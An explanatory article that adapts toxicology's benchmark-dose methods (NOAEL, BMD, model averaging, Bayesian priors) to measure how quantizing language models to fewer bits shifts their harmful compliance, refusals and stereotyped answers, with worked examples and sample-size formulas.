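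Storing a model in 8 bits is still a dose above zero, because it can change the model's decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compared 8-bit GGUF copies of two decision-making models with a simple restart of the software. The 8-bit copies changed 21 decisions in one model and 25 in the other, about 1 percent in each case, and the restarts changed none. In Kaya's models, such changes largely cancelled out.

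At 4 bits, the rate changed significantly in only two of the six combinations of model and test. Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent with a forced start, and Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent with a free start.

| Change at 4 bits (percentage points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

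The size of the first shift is uncertain. Kaya labelled 800 forced-start replies by hand without knowing which build had produced them. By these labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33. Most of the disagreement with the judge came from replies that had started to comply when they hit the 128-token limit, which Kaya tended to count as harmful and the judge didn't. Both sets of labels show a rise, though Kaya was the only human labeller.

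The 4-bit build of Llama complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. It was reacting to the style as well as to the harm, so the drop in compliance doesn't mean that quantization made it safer.

Kaya then built seven copies whose weights differed from the original by exactly as much as 4-bit rounding changes them, but in a different pattern. Three copies shuffled the rounding errors within each group of 64 weights, three used random Gaussian noise of the same size, and one, the mirror, reversed the sign of every error. If size alone determined the effect, all seven should have behaved like the real 4-bit build.

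By any measure of size, including step and noise power, the real build, the random copies and the mirror all received the same dose, but their results differed. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real build moved by +6.2 points, the six random copies by an average of +0.4, and the mirror by −3.0. In Llama-3.2-3B, the real build moved by −10.3 points, the random copies by an average of −1.1, and the mirror by +3.7. Neither mirror differs significantly from zero, but each differs clearly from its real build.

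The average for Llama makes the result look clearer than it is. The three shuffled copies moved by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, and the three Gaussian copies by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. Shuffling keeps the same error values within each group, so the values themselves, and not just their arrangement, may account for part of the real shift. Six random draws also give only a rough estimate of the effect of a random error this large.

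### When the same error grows

Kaya got the study's clearest dose-response curve by scaling the actual 4-bit rounding error. Each copy of a model had weights W + aE, where W is the original weights, E is the rounding error and a is the dose. The change in behaviour was nearly proportional to a, at +4.6 points per unit of a for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Dose a | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies (points) | Likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance (points) | Likelihood loss |
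|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| ½ | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| 1 | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| 2 | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

Likelihood loss here is the average fall in log probability per token on the original model's own harmless replies. Doubling the error multiplied this loss by between 4 and 8, which is roughly quadratic or steeper growth, while the shift in compliance roughly doubled. At half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B already showed more than half of its full shift in compliance, with about an eighth of the likelihood loss. A loss of 0.005 lowers the typical token's probability by half a percent, which an operator's perplexity check would probably miss.

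This fits Almeida Felicio's argument that a shift in decisions grows with the error, while likelihood loss grows with the square of the error. It also shows that every scale based on the error's size is limited, because it leaves out the error's direction. Unlike a chemical dose, which can't be negative, a rounding error can be reversed, and doing so appears to reverse the harm.

### Two builds with equal bits

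Formats with the same bit count produce errors in different directions, so they could have different effects. Kaya measured several formats on the two combinations of model and test where the standard 4-bit build had shifted. The bit counts include the stored scales.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
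| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Standard 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

AWQ stores exactly as many bits as the standard format, but it reproduced the shift in Qwen and not in Llama. MXFP4, a floating-point format with unevenly spaced values, had the largest weight error and lost the most likelihood in every model, yet it didn't change Qwen's rate and changed Llama's more than any other format did. Q4_K_M changed neither model's rate. Its extra half a bit doesn't explain this, because a standard build with smaller groups also stores 5.00 bits and still raised Qwen's harmful replies by 4.1 points.

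"4-bit" may therefore refer to a class of substances, as "alcohol" does, rather than a dose of one. Ten millilitres of ethanol is about what a single measure of spirits contains, but the same volume of methanol can blind an adult. A limit on millilitres of alcohol would make no sense without specifying which alcohol, and a limit of 4 bits has the same problem without specifying the format. On this view, the substance is the combination of model, format, group size and any sample text, since changing any of them changes the error.

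Kaya's evidence comes from three small models, but larger audits are consistent with it. One that Kaya cites covered 66 quantized variants and found that no method was consistently safest. Among Kadadekar's 4-bit copies, only the AWQ and GPTQ versions refused much less often. The effect on bias also varies in direction. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), 26 of 50 quantized configurations gave fewer biased answers than the original. Twenty of those 26 also declined more often to answer questions they could have answered, so some of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. None of these audits used matched errors, so they show that builds differ but not why.

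A better measure of the dose the model receives might put the formats back on one scale. Kaya tried the most obvious candidate, the internal direction associated with refusing, which Kadadekar had also found uninformative. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real error pushed the model away from refusing, and larger doses pushed it further. But MXFP4 and one of the Gaussian copies pushed it nearly as far without making it more compliant. Across all 15 builds, the correlation between the push and the behaviour was too weak to distinguish from chance.

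### A ladder within one format

The dose scale arguably doesn't need to be universal. A toxicologist can study methanol without converting it to ethanol, and a developer who studies one model in one format can still order its builds by bits. This ordering makes sense arithmetically, because removing a bit from an evenly spaced grid reliably enlarges the typical error. Rath and Maliakkal's results for Phi-3.5-mini rise with each step down in bits. Ferrara fitted a slope to six quantized builds of Qwen3.6-27B, using the logarithm of the measured bits as the dose. When the model reasoned before answering, each halving of the bits raised the odds that it endorsed a stereotype by 20 percent, with an interval from 9 to 31 percent.

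Fewer bits don't always mean a larger loss when the compression methods differ. Ferrara also tested Bonsai-27B, a model trained from Qwen3.6-27B to work at about 1 bit per weight. It challenged or declined the stereotype 28 points less often than the original when asked to continue articles that opened with one. An ordinary 2.3-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B did so 54 points less often than the original, mostly because it repeated the prompt instead of continuing the article.

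Even within one format, lowering the precision isn't quite the same as raising the dose of one substance. Each precision level has its own grid, so the 3-bit error is not a larger copy of the 4-bit error. In the earlier example, the weight of 0.05 moves by +0.010 at 4 bits, −0.007 at 3 and +0.050 at 2. Kaya's straight lines come from enlarging a single error, so they don't show that results at real precision levels will also fall on a straight line. The error's direction seems to matter most at mild doses, where harm could rise at one level and fall at the next. At very low precision, the error is so large that general damage probably outweighs the effect of its direction, which would explain why results look most orderly there.

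Real sets of builds also include few bit widths in the range where the response changes fastest. None of Ferrara's builds fell between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, and the largest losses began somewhere in that gap. A researcher could fill such a gap with copies of the model that contain scaled errors, as Kaya did, but those copies use full 16-bit weights and save no memory, so no operator would serve them. They can show the shape of the curve for one error, but only a test of the build that people will run can show whether that build lies on the curve.

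## How is a benchmark dose estimated, and how does it improve on "no effect seen"?

Toxicologists call the highest tested dose with no detected harm the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. In the preservative example, it was 30 milligrams per kilogram. This dose may still have a harmful effect that the study missed, and small studies miss more effects than large ones.

If the toxicologists had put only 10 rats in each group and seen lesions at roughly the same rates as before, in 0, 0, 1 and 3 rats, the difference between 0 and 3 could have been due to chance. The NOAEL would then rise to the top dose of 100 milligrams, and the limit would rise from 0.3 milligrams to 1. With 500 rats per group and lesions in 20, 20, 40 and 150, chance would no longer explain the excess at 30 milligrams, so the NOAEL would fall to 10 milligrams and the limit to 0.1. The preservative is equally toxic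 in all three studies, but the smallest gives a limit ten times as high as the largest. Crump (1984) objected in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* that this penalises companies for running large studies, and that regulators had to set minimum group sizes to compensate.

The NOAEL also depends on how many prompts are tested. In Rath and Maliakkal's results for Phi-3.5-mini, about a fifth of the previously unstereotyped answers became stereotyped at 3 bits, but only 3.4 percent did at 4 bits. A researcher with 20 questions would expect about four stereotyped answers at 3 bits, just too few to distinguish from zero, and would report a NOAEL of 3 bits. With 100 questions, the 21 or so at 3 bits would clearly differ from zero but the three at 4 bits would not, so the NOAEL would be 4 bits. With the 10,393 questions the study followed, even the 8-bit result differs from zero,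 so there is no NOAEL.

A dose identified as a NOAEL can still cause harm. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) summarises simulations and re-analyses of old experiments as showing that, on average, the response at the NOAEL was about 5 to 20 percent above that of the controls. More and colleagues put the effect at the NOAEL close to 10 percent for yes-or-no outcomes. They describe this figure in one place as the average estimated effect and in another as the median of the upper bounds on the effect. If it is a median upper bound, the typical effect is smaller than 10 percent.

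A NOAEL also has to be one of the doses tested, so it depends on which doses the researchers chose. Crump imagines a company whose two-year study finds slight weight loss even at the lowest dose. The regulator rules that there is no NOAEL, and the company repeats the study at lower doses, although the first results already showed the dose at which the effect would fade out. A NOAEL depends on judgement too, because assessors can disagree about whether a small change is adverse. Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017), in *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, give this as one reason two expert bodies reached different decisions about residues of the veterinary drug ractopamine.

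### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a quantized model fulfils none of n harmful prompts. If its true rate of fulfilling them is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this result is approximately

upper bound = 3 / n.

Seeing no failures in 300 prompts therefore rules out failure rates above about 1 percent, and ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts. Some analyses use a stricter bound, the rate at which there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing no failures, which is about 3.7 / n. On that basis, EPA calculates that a true rate of up to 31 percent is compatible with no response in 10 animals, and up to 7 percent with none in 50.

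It takes many more prompts to detect a small rise above a baseline that isn't zero. Suppose each build gets its own set of prompts, and the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁ at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of prompts per build is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

A rise from 1 to 2 percent needs about 2,300 prompts per build, from 5 to 6 percent about 8,200, and from 20 to 21 percent about 25,600. Giving both builds the same prompts usually reduces the number, because only the answers that flip add noise. If f is the share that flip in either direction, the formula becomes

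n = 7.85 × [f − (p₁ − p₀)²] / (p₁ − p₀)².

Detecting a one-point rise takes about 2,300 prompts if 3 percent of answers flip and about 8,600 if 11 percent flip, whatever the baseline. Many published safety tests use a few hundred prompts, so they can't be expected to detect a rise this small.

These formulas treat every prompt as independent evidence, which near-duplicates are not. Toxicologists have the same problem with litters, since pups with the same mother tend to respond alike. More and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes the intervals too narrow. They recommend a model with a correlation ρ between members of a litter. For groups of m prompts, this model reduces the effective sample to

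n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a set of 3,000 prompts contains 100 requests in 30 wordings each, with ρ = 0.5. The set provides as much information as about 194 independent prompts, so a run with no failures rules out failure rates above 1.5 percent, rather than above 0.1 percent.

Repeating a question with different random seeds (numbers that set the model's random choices) adds even less information if the answers rarely change. Rath and Maliakkal ran every question five times and got 60,740 answers from each build. At 16 bits, the model gave the stereotyped answer to nearly every question either in all five runs or in none. With a correlation of 0.95 between runs, five runs of one question carry about as much information as 1.04 separate questions. The effective sample is smaller still because the questions come from a much smaller number of templates, filled in with different groups and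 names.

### From a curve to a dose

Crump proposed replacing the NOAEL with a dose calculated from a curve fitted to all the groups. The researcher chooses a small change in response, the benchmark response (BMR), usually an extra risk between 1 and 10 percent. The benchmark dose (BMD) is the dose at which the curve reaches the BMR. Crump used "benchmark dose" for the lower confidence bound on that dose, but later guidance calls the best estimate the BMD and its lower and upper bounds the BMDL and BMDU. The BMDL normally serves as the point of departure.

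In *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis*, Fang, Piegorsch and Barnes (2014) analyse a study in which the US National Toxicology Program exposed groups of 50 female mice to cumene, an industrial solvent, for two years. Lung tumours appeared in 4 mice in the control group, 31 at 125 parts per million (ppm) of cumene in the air, 42 at 250 ppm and 46 at 500 ppm. Far more mice developed tumours at every dose than in the control group, so the study has no no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL).

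The next step is to fit a curve. Fang and colleagues use one of the simplest,

P(d) = 1 − exp(−β₀ − β₁d),

where P(d) is the probability of a tumour at dose d, β₀ sets the background rate and β₁ sets how fast the risk rises. For any pair of values, the researcher can calculate how probable the observed results would be. This probability is the likelihood. If x of the n animals in a group develop tumours, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

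Σ [x ln P(d) + (n − x) ln(1 − P(d))],

summed over the groups. The likelihood is highest at a background rate of 8.7 percent and β₁ = 0.006175 per ppm. The background cancels out of the extra risk, which is 1 − exp(−β₁d). Setting this equal to the BMR and solving for d gives

BMD = −ln(1 − BMR) / β₁ = 0.1054 / 0.006175 = 17.1 ppm

for a BMR of 10 percent.

Other doses near 17.1 ppm would fit the data almost as well. To find the bounds by profile likelihood, the researcher fixes the BMD at another value, adjusts the background rate to fit the data as well as possible, and notes how far the log-likelihood falls. The bounds are the doses at which it has fallen by 1.35, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of error on each side. For cumene, the log-likelihood is −84.20 at the best fit and falls to −85.55 at the BMDL and BMDU, which are about 14 and 21 ppm. Fang and colleagues get a lower bound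 of 13.6 ppm with a simpler method, which assumes that the estimate's error is normally distributed. Crump preferred likelihood because bounds based on the normal distribution can be implausibly close together at low doses and depend on how the researcher writes the equation.

With four times as many mice and the same tumour rates, the BMDL would rise from 14 to about 15.5 ppm. A larger study therefore supports a higher limit, whereas a larger study tends to lower the limit when a NOAEL is used. The method relies on the curve, though, and here the BMD is only about a seventh of the lowest dose tested. More and colleagues advise against relying on the BMDL when the BMD is below a tenth of that dose. Crump's remedy was to choose a BMR near the smallest effect the experiment can measure, so that different curves give similar results.

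### A worked example: stereotypes at five precisions

Rath and Maliakkal's study of Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B covers enough precision levels for this kind of calculation. It used 12,148 questions about age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status from BBQ, a social bias benchmark. Each question offers two groups of people and an "unknown" option, which is always the correct answer. The models answered with a single letter at a temperature of 0.3.

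Averaged over the models, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 percent at 16 bits to 24.2 percent at 3 bits, while the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 percent. The increase in stereotyped answers was largest for questions about socioeconomic status, at 9.8 points. Perplexity was a poor predictor of which model would have the largest share of questions with newly stereotyped answers. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by 10.2 percent in Mistral and 27.5 percent in Qwen, but Mistral's share of these questions was almost three times Qwen's. According to the abstract, perplexity at 4 bits rose by less than 3 percent in all three models, but the paper's table gives 4.0 percent for Qwen and 10.5 percent for Phi.

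The benchmark doses below come from the shares of newly stereotyped questions, with the dose defined as 2^−b for b bits, which is close to the step size. Neighbouring results are joined by a Weibull curve, one of those Crump suggested. With a baseline of zero, its equation is

P(d) = 1 − exp(−αd^k),

where k controls how sharply the curve bends. On this curve, −ln(1 − P) grows by the same factor with each bit removed. For Phi it is 0.0346 at 4 bits and 0.2370 at 3, a factor of 6.85. A 10 percent response corresponds to 0.1054, which is 3.05 times the 4-bit value. Since ln 3.05 / ln 6.85 = 0.58, the curve reaches 10 percent at 4 − 0.58 = 3.42 bits. Using noise power as the dose would give the same answer, because squaring the dose only halves k.

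| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | BMD for 10% | BMD for 5% | BMD for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 3.42 bits | 3.80 bits | 6.55 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 3.50 bits | 4.13 bits | 5.89 bits |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | Below 3 bits | 3.18 bits | 4.79 bits |

More bits mean a lower dose, so the model with the highest number in a column is the most sensitive. Mistral is the most sensitive at a BMR of 10 or 5 percent, and Phi at 1 percent. Qwen does not reach 10 percent in the range tested. Extending its curve would put the BMD near 2.5 bits, but the study has no data there. A sudden collapse between 3 and 2 bits would make that estimate meaningless.

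Mistral's BMD for 1 percent is fragile for another reason. Mistral's share is 0.9 percent at both 8 and 6 bits, so if both shares were 0.1 percentage points higher, the BMD would be 8 bits or higher.

If every question counted as independent, the BMDL for Phi's 10 percent response would be about 3.44 bits, only 0.02 bits from the BMD. This small gap is misleading because the choice of curve matters much more than sampling error. Joining the 4-bit and 3-bit results with a straight line instead of a Weibull curve moves the BMD to 3.54 bits. A developer who wants to stay below a 10 percent response would have to choose 4 bits for Phi, because this format comes only in whole bits. Staying below 1 percent would require 8 bits, the next precision tested above 6.55.

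### A baseline that is zero by construction

All of these doses assume that the 16-bit model gives no new stereotyped answers. But Rath and Maliakkal selected the questions because the 16-bit model had avoided the stereotype on all five runs. A question with a small chance of drawing a stereotyped answer can pass that selection by luck and then draw one in a later run, even if the model has not changed. Suppose 2 percent of the selected questions had a one-in-ten chance of drawing a stereotyped answer on each run. In five new runs at 16 bits, 41 percent of those questions would draw at least one, or 0.8 percent of the whole set. That is about as large as the shares reported at 8 bits, which range from 0.1 to 0.9 percent.

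The proper control is therefore a second set of 16-bit runs with fresh seeds, scored like the quantized builds. It would have added 182,220 answers, a fifth of the study's total. If this control had given 0.4 percent for Phi, subtracting that would lower the 10 percent BMD only from 3.42 to 3.39 bits. It would lower the 1 percent BMD from 6.55 to 5.83 bits, so a precision of 6 bits would pass instead of failing.

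Phi's curve gives weak evidence that this has happened. The fitted k is about 0.7 between 8 and 4 bits, but 2.8 between 4 and 3 bits. Crump excluded values of k below 1 because they imply that harm rises fastest just above a dose of zero, which he considered implausible. A constant background of random changes would produce the same flat stretch between 8 and 4 bits.

The number of runs also affects the result, because a question counts as newly stereotyped after a single stereotyped answer. If each run has a 1 percent chance of a stereotyped answer, 5 runs would flag 4.9 percent of questions and 20 runs would flag 18 percent. EPA reports a similar problem with birth defects. The NOAEL was on average 0.7 times the BMDL for a 10 percent response when researchers calculated the share of affected fetuses in each litter, but two to three times the BMDL when they counted litters with any affected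 fetus.

The 3-bit result is much harder to attribute to luck. At 3 bits, 21.1 percent of Phi's selected questions drew at least one stereotyped answer, and the average share of stereotyped answers across all the selected questions was 19.5 percent. The questions that changed therefore drew the stereotype in more than four of their five runs on average.

However, this measure counts changes in only one direction. Questions that already drew stereotypes at 16 bits did so less often at 3 bits, with the average falling from 95.8 to 70.6 percent. Rath and Maliakkal interpret a large effect on questions with some stereotyping at baseline as amplified bias. That effect is 0.742 on a standard scale for differences between proportions, and this fall is close to it at 0.73 on the same scale, so the large effect appears to be a decrease in stereotyping. For Phi, the share of stereotyped answers to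 all questions rose by 13.7 points from about 17.6 percent, which gives an extra risk of 16.6 percent instead of 21.1.

The difference between gross and net change could matter more at 4 bits. Hua and colleagues found that answers flipped while average bias scores held steady, and some of those flips were on BBQ questions of the same kind.

### Other controls

Changing the serving software, like changing the seed, can alter a model's decisions. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, switching a 16-bit model to different serving software changed between 6 and 16 of 2,400 decisions. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest such change, 16, was not clearly distinguishable from the 25 changes caused by 8-bit quantization. Researchers who run the baseline and the quantized model on different software could therefore mistake an effect of the software for an effect of the dose.

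Restarting a model can also change its decisions, and one repeat may not be enough to detect this. A 4-bit build of the same model gave 22 different decisions between its first and second starts, 22 between its first and third, and only 4 between its second and third. Quantization changed 136 decisions, so restart noise was up to a sixth as large. The study recommends repeating both the quantized build and the baseline, within the same software, and reporting the largest difference between restarts.

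A different control tests whether a safety result is due only to general damage to the model. *Bits or permutations* (2026) uses 16-bit results to calculate how a model would behave if random errors lowered its accuracy to that of the quantized copy. When the answer options were reordered, two small quantized models changed their answers no more often than this calculation predicted. However, they preferred particular answer positions more strongly than predicted. In the model with 0.6 billion parameters, this preference measured 0.53 at 4 bits, compared with a predicted 0.06.

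This matters for Rath and Maliakkal's results because their models also chose between lettered options. Random guessing would pick the stereotype a third of the time. At 3 bits, Mistral picked it more often than that, and Phi nearly as often. Guessing afresh on each run wouldn't explain why the models kept picking the stereotype on the same questions, but a fixed preference for one letter could. Repeating the questions with the options in a different order would help distinguish a letter preference from a return of stereotypes.

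### Choosing the benchmark response

Toxicologists often use a BMR of 10 percent because a typical animal study can't reliably measure anything smaller, not because they judge harming one animal in ten to be acceptable. Davis, Gift and Zhao, in *Dichotomous Models*, a set of EPA training slides, recommend always reporting the 10 percent result so that studies can be compared. They allow 5 percent for overt harm or unusually sensitive studies, and more than 10 percent for signs that come before harm. In its assessment of the solvent trichloroethylene, EPA (2015) used 10 or 5 percent for most effects but 1 percent for heart malformations in fetuses.

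Because language models are cheap to test, a developer can set a lower BMR for more serious harms, for example 5 percent for refusals of harmless questions, 1 percent for stereotyped answers and 0.1 percent for help with weapons. The developer should choose these values before seeing the results. More and colleagues advise against raising the BMR afterwards to get a more convenient dose. In the worked example, raising it from 1 to 5 percent would lower the precision that Phi needs from 8 bits to 4.

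The choice also determines which builds need the most prompts. For Phi's 10 percent response, almost all the information comes from the 4-bit and 3-bit builds, and more questions at 8 bits would barely change the estimate. For a 1 percent response, the 8-bit and 6-bit builds and the repeated baseline matter most. More and colleagues look for at least three clearly different levels of response, or several low doses with responses similar to the control's and a higher dose with a clearly different response. A study of only 16, 8 and 3 bits could meet that standard and still leave a wide gap where the curve bends.

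For the gravest harms, the supply of distinct prompts limits how small a BMR a study can support. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent takes about 23,500 prompts per build if each build gets its own set. A computer can run that many quickly, but it would be hard to write 23,500 distinct requests for help with a chemical weapon. Rewording a few hundred requests to reach that number would provide less information than the same number of distinct requests.

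## What if nobody knows the shape of the curve?

A benchmark dose depends on the equation used for the curve. Toxicologists rarely understand a harm well enough to derive that equation from biology, so they try several standard ones. In the four below, P(d) is the probability of harm at dose d, g is the background rate, and the researcher estimates the other parameters from the data.

Logistic: P(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − bd))

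Log-logistic: P(d) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a − b ln d))

Weibull: P(d) = g + (1 − g)(1 − exp(−αd^k))

Quantal-linear: P(d) = g + (1 − g)(1 − exp(−βd))

The quantal-linear curve, which gave the cumene result of 17.1 ppm, is a Weibull curve with k fixed at 1. The table shows the best fit of each curve to the same cumene data.

| Curve | 0 ppm | 125 ppm | 250 ppm | 500 ppm | BMD for 10% | BMD for 1% |
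|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed tumours | 8% | 62% | 84% | 92% | | |
| Log-logistic | 8% | 63% | 82% | 93% | 22 ppm | 4.5 ppm |
| Quantal-linear | 9% | 58% | 80% | 96% | 17 ppm | 1.6 ppm |
| Weibull | 8% | 64% | 81% | 93% | 6 ppm | 0.25 ppm |
| Logistic | 21% | 49% | 78% | 98% | 41 ppm | 4.6 ppm |

The logistic curve fits the control group poorly, but the other three come within 5 percentage points of every result. Their benchmark doses still differ by a factor of more than three for a 10 percent response and by a factor of 18 for a 1 percent response. At low doses, the extra risk on each of these three curves is roughly proportional to a power of the dose. The power is 1.5 for the log-logistic curve, 1 for the quantal-linear and 0.73 for the Weibull. Halving the dose therefore divides the extra risk by about 2.8, 2 and 1.7 respectively, so the curves' risk estimates differ by a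 larger factor with each halving.

### Weighting the curves

The researcher could keep the curve that fits best and discard the others. But Fang, Piegorsch and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Analysis Via Reparameterized Quantal-Response Models*, cite earlier work in which a popular selection rule picked the wrong curve almost as often as the right one. Model averaging keeps all the curves and gives more weight to those that fit better. One version uses that same rule, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), to set the weights:

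AIC = 2p − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood at the best fit. A lower AIC is better. Each extra parameter adds 2, because a more flexible curve can fit random noise. If Δ is the difference between a curve's AIC and the lowest AIC in the set, the curve's weight is

w = exp(−Δ/2) / Σ exp(−Δ/2).

Suppose three curves have differences of 0, 2 and 6. The exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 1.42, gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

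For cumene, the log-logistic curve has the lowest AIC. The quantal-linear curve is 0.1 above it, the Weibull 0.4 and the logistic 13.6, so the weights are 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 and less than 0.001. Averaging the curves with these weights puts the 10 percent benchmark dose at about 14 ppm. To find the bounds with a bootstrap, the researcher simulates many new data sets, repeats the analysis on each and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

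### The Bayesian version

EFSA recommended model averaging in 2017, and More and colleagues changed the recommended method to a Bayesian one in 2022. A Bayesian analysis starts with priors, which express how plausible each possibility is before the experiment. Each curve gets a prior weight, normally the same for all, and each parameter gets a prior distribution. EFSA's software rewrites the equations to make the BMD a parameter, so toxicologists can state directly what they already know about it. The analysis then combines the priors with the data to produce posterior distributions.

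A curve's new weight depends on its marginal likelihood, which is its likelihood averaged over the prior:

m = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for the curve's parameters and π is their prior. Multiplying m by the curve's prior weight, and dividing by the total for all the curves, gives the posterior weight. A very flexible curve usually has many parameter values that fit badly. These pull down its average, so complexity carries a penalty here too.

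In the final step, the researcher mixes the curves' posterior distributions of the BMD. If two curves have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the researcher can draw 7,000 values from the first curve's posterior and 3,000 from the second's, then sort them all. The 500th smallest value is the BMDL and the 9,500th is the BMDU.

Fang and colleagues averaged eight curves for cumene. The log-logistic curve got 37 percent of the weight, the similar log-probit curve 35 percent and the quantal-linear curve 23 percent. The averaged benchmark dose was 27 ppm, with a lower bound of 15 ppm. The logistic curve alone would have given a lower bound of 36 ppm, which would have made the limit more than twice as high. The Weibull curve got only 4 percent, and its benchmark dose was 24 ppm instead of 6, largely because the analysis did not allow k to fall below 1. Averaging reduces the risk of choosing a bad curve, but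 someone still has to decide which curves to allow.

More and colleagues give several reasons for the change. The posterior from one study can serve as the prior for the next, and a prior can give implausible parameter values low probability without ruling them out. The bounds are easier to interpret, because there is a 5 percent probability that the true BMD is below the BMDL. The method also usually takes less computing than a bootstrap.

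### Is it more accurate?

In *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination*, Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026) compared EFSA's Bayesian software with PROAST, an older program that uses AIC and the bootstrap. They simulated 1,000 experiments based on a study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and excluded 353 that showed no clear effect of dose. EFSA advises assessors to consider alternatives to a BMDL if the BMDU is more than 50 times as high. In the remaining experiments, 83 percent of the Bayesian estimates met this criterion, compared with 3 percent of PROAST's.

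A narrow interval is only useful if it contains the true dose, which both kinds should do 90 percent of the time. The Bayesian intervals did so 87 percent of the time and PROAST's 94 percent. A BMDL that is too high is the more dangerous error when setting limits, and it should occur in only 5 percent of cases. It occurred in 10 percent of cases with the Bayesian method and 4 percent with PROAST.

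Much of the difference in width seems to come from one rule in PROAST. The rule requires a falling response to eventually drop by at least 23 percent, but in the bisphenol A study the response levelled off about 9 percent below the controls. On the original data, PROAST's BMDU was 363 times its BMDL, compared with 23 times for the Bayesian method. When Aerts and colleagues removed the rule, PROAST's ratio fell to 15. In another simulation, where the response rose very steeply just above zero, the two methods did about equally badly, with intervals that contained the true dose only 77 and 72 percent of the time. Two of the four authors work for EFSA.

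The Bayesian method has a clearer advantage in very small studies. With eight litters at each of four doses, PROAST's lower bound varied from almost zero to above 0.25 milligrams per kilogram depending on the number of bootstrap runs. Language-model studies usually have hundreds or thousands of prompts, so they should rarely have this problem.

### Priors and approximations

Minewaki, Ohigashi and Sozu (2024), in *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models*, analysed the same animal data with the default priors of two other programs. One data set had doses of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, at which 1, 2, 5 and 11 of 20 animals responded. The benchmark dose was 0.54 with one program's priors and 0.35 with the other's.

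A flat prior doesn't avoid the problem, because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. Suppose a researcher studying quantization believes that the benchmark dose is equally likely to lie anywhere between the 16-bit baseline and 3 bits. If the researcher measures dose as the number of bits removed, this prior gives an 8 percent chance that the benchmark dose lies between 4 and 3 bits. If the researcher measures dose as the step size, the chance is 53 percent.

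The marginal likelihood is also hard to calculate because its integral usually has no exact solution, so software has to approximate it. Minewaki and colleagues checked several approximations against averages over a billion random draws. In one data set, the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a bell curve around its peak, gave the Weibull curve 61 percent of the weight instead of 3 percent, and the log-logistic curve none instead of 41 percent. The resulting benchmark dose was 0.20 instead of 0.27.

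That failure occurred with flat priors and a control group in which no animal responded. Some measures for language models are always zero at baseline by definition, such as the share of the baseline's refusals that turn into compliance, so they could cause the same failure. A slower method called bridge sampling was accurate in every case and took about 30 seconds. EFSA's software uses the Laplace approximation by default and offers bridge sampling as an option, though Minewaki and colleagues did not test it with EFSA's own curves and priors.

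### Too few builds to tell the curves apart

When Fang and colleagues simulated experiments with 1,000 animals per dose, averaging the candidate curves worked almost as well as knowing the right curve in advance. But those experiments had four doses and the candidates always included the right curve, whereas studies of quantization often have fewer doses and may not include it.

Suppose a study tests the baseline build, a 4-bit build and a 3-bit build, and finds an extra risk of 2 percent at 4 bits and 20 percent at 3. Weibull, log-logistic and log-probit curves can all pass through these points. With step size as the dose, all three put the 10 percent benchmark dose between 3.3 and 3.4 bits, so a developer would choose 4 bits whichever curve was right. For a 0.1 percent response, the Weibull and log-logistic curves give 5.3 bits, so the developer would need a 6-bit build, but the log-probit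 curve gives 4.9, which would allow a 5-bit build.

Testing more prompts would not show which of the three curves is right. They fit equally well and have the same number of parameters, so each gets an AIC weight of one third however large the study is. Only testing another build, such as one at 5 or 6 bits, could distinguish between them.

### When the response jumps

The standard curves can also be too smooth. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B's refusals collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, although the step size grows only by a factor of 2.3. A Weibull curve through both results would need a k of about 6.8, but EFSA's default prior rules out values above 5. With k at 5, a curve that passes through the measured 0.8 percent at 3 bits reaches only 43 percent at 2 bits, where the measured value is 91.8 percent.

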